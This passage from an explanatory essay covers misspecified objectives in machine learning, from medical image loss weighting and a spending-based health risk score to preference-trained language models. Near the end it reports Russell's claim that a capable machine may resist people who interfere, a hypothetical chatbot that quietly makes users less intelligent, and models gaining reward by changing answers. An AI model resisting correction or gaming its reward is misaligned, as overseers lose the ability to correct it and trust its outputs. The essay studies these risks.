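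Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this works. They trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and everyday objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. In each main comparison, they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version of the model with those weights in the loss function, and the other with an unweighted loss, applying the weights to its predictions afterwards. They repeated each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the model trained on it.

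For a simple choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia, the later adjustment turns a predicted probability q into

weighted prediction = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia gets a weighted prediction of 50%, so the system treats anyone above 1% as a case.

| Class with extra weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
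| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of image | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds of image | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training every time, including in a test that weighted each disease by its rarity. Except for infiltration, the worst of the five runs with weights applied after training did better than the best of the five with weighted training.

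Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a loss function's effect on how well the model learns to tell cases apart from its effect on what the model reports. Heavy weights make the model report pneumonia on weak evidence, as the doctor would want, but they also reduce the benefit of learning to tell patients apart. With the 99-to-1 weights, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a weighted prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% chance gets 99%. Learning to distinguish these two patients would reduce the model's loss only slightly, so training does less to teach it how.

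The benefit for actual decisions was smaller. When the researchers scored the final yes-or-no classifications by the same priorities, later adjustment improved the result by 5.8% for pneumonia and made no difference on average for enlarged hearts or infiltration. Weighted training also did better than a model with no weights, so the finding is only about when to apply the priorities. The experiments used only a few image collections and mostly one very lopsided ratio. Under the theory, weighted training can do better than later adjustment when cases are easy to tell apart from the start.

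This complicates the misspecification reading. The formula that best expresses what people want may not be the best one to train on, so a developer cannot always repair a system by writing the true goal into its loss function. The result supports the advice of Kleinberg and colleagues to make predictions as accurate as possible and bring in values when using them. But this assumes that the label is right. A doctor can adjust an X-ray model's estimate of the chance of pneumonia, but if a model estimates spending instead of need, reweighting its errors would not supply the missing information about need.

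### Choosing who sets the target and who can overrule it

If the choice of target is a decision about values, someone outside the development team should probably review it. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics a formal role in development, to question assumptions and trace how a system might fail. They also favour *assurance cases*, documents in which an organisation makes a specific claim about a system's safety and lists the evidence for it. For the spending score, the claim might have been that patients with equal scores have equal needs. Looking for evidence of this would have led to the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made.

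The critics also need some power. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but managers launched it anyway. A reviewer who can only comment on a label may make the process look careful without changing the label. Including patients would help, since their interests may differ from those of both the hospital and the supplier. However, most of the evidence that such reviews produce better targets comes from other industries.

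Human override is a much more common safeguard, and Optum cited it in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The evidence for it is mixed. Doctors barely changed the racial gap in enrolment at the audited hospital, but child-welfare staff in Allegheny County narrowed the gap in investigations. The effect probably depends on what staff know and have time to do.

A doctor who sees a "risk score" may reasonably assume that it measures risk to health. The hospital could easily rename it "predicted spending" so that doctors would know when to distrust it. However, doctors would still be unable to help patients whom the software never flagged.

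Kroll and colleagues warn that human review can also shift blame. They borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A doctor who accepts a ranking may be held responsible for a label that a supplier chose years before.

### Evidence about more capable systems

Rudner and Toner expected specification problems in narrow systems to do little harm, because people would usually notice them quickly or the damage would be limited. The spending score is strong evidence against that, since it did one simple task and hospitals still used it widely without noticing the fault. A misspecified objective can cause serious harm even in a system that is not especially intelligent, and good results on standard tests can help hide the problem.

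In his argument about more powerful machines, Russell claims that people are bad at specifying what they want, and the cases described here support that claim. He also claims that a highly capable machine with a wrong objective will act to achieve it anyway, and may resist people who try to interfere. Predictive scores provide no evidence for or against this second claim, because they do not act. They also do not show that harm always grows with ability, since better predictions of spending would not have widened the fixed gap.

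Human checking may also become harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a person inspects 300 random runs of a system in a simulator and finds them all acceptable, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs are acceptable. This holds only if the person can recognise an unacceptable run. The paper's example of a failure is a chatbot that makes people happier by making them less intelligent. A reviewer might never notice this because nobody is recording intelligence. An auditor with only a hospital's bills would have a similar problem, even with a much simpler system.

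Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about future AI as a distraction from the organisations that cause harm now. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that ordinary technologies also embody values, but that AI systems have more freedom to find solutions that surprise their designers. The evidence on predictive scores fits either position.

Current language models combine the two kinds of system. Smart and colleagues describe a common method in which developers collect people's preferences between answers, turn them into a reward function, and train the model to maximise it. A preference between two answers is a proxy for what people value, just as a bill was a proxy for need. Most of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead, in some cases using judgements from other language models. Unlike the hospital's model, though,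 a language model trained this way can earn a higher reward by changing its answers. A developer could look for a faulty label as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by comparing it with a more direct measure of the goal. To find out whether the model exploits the fault, the developer would also have to study how its answers change during training.
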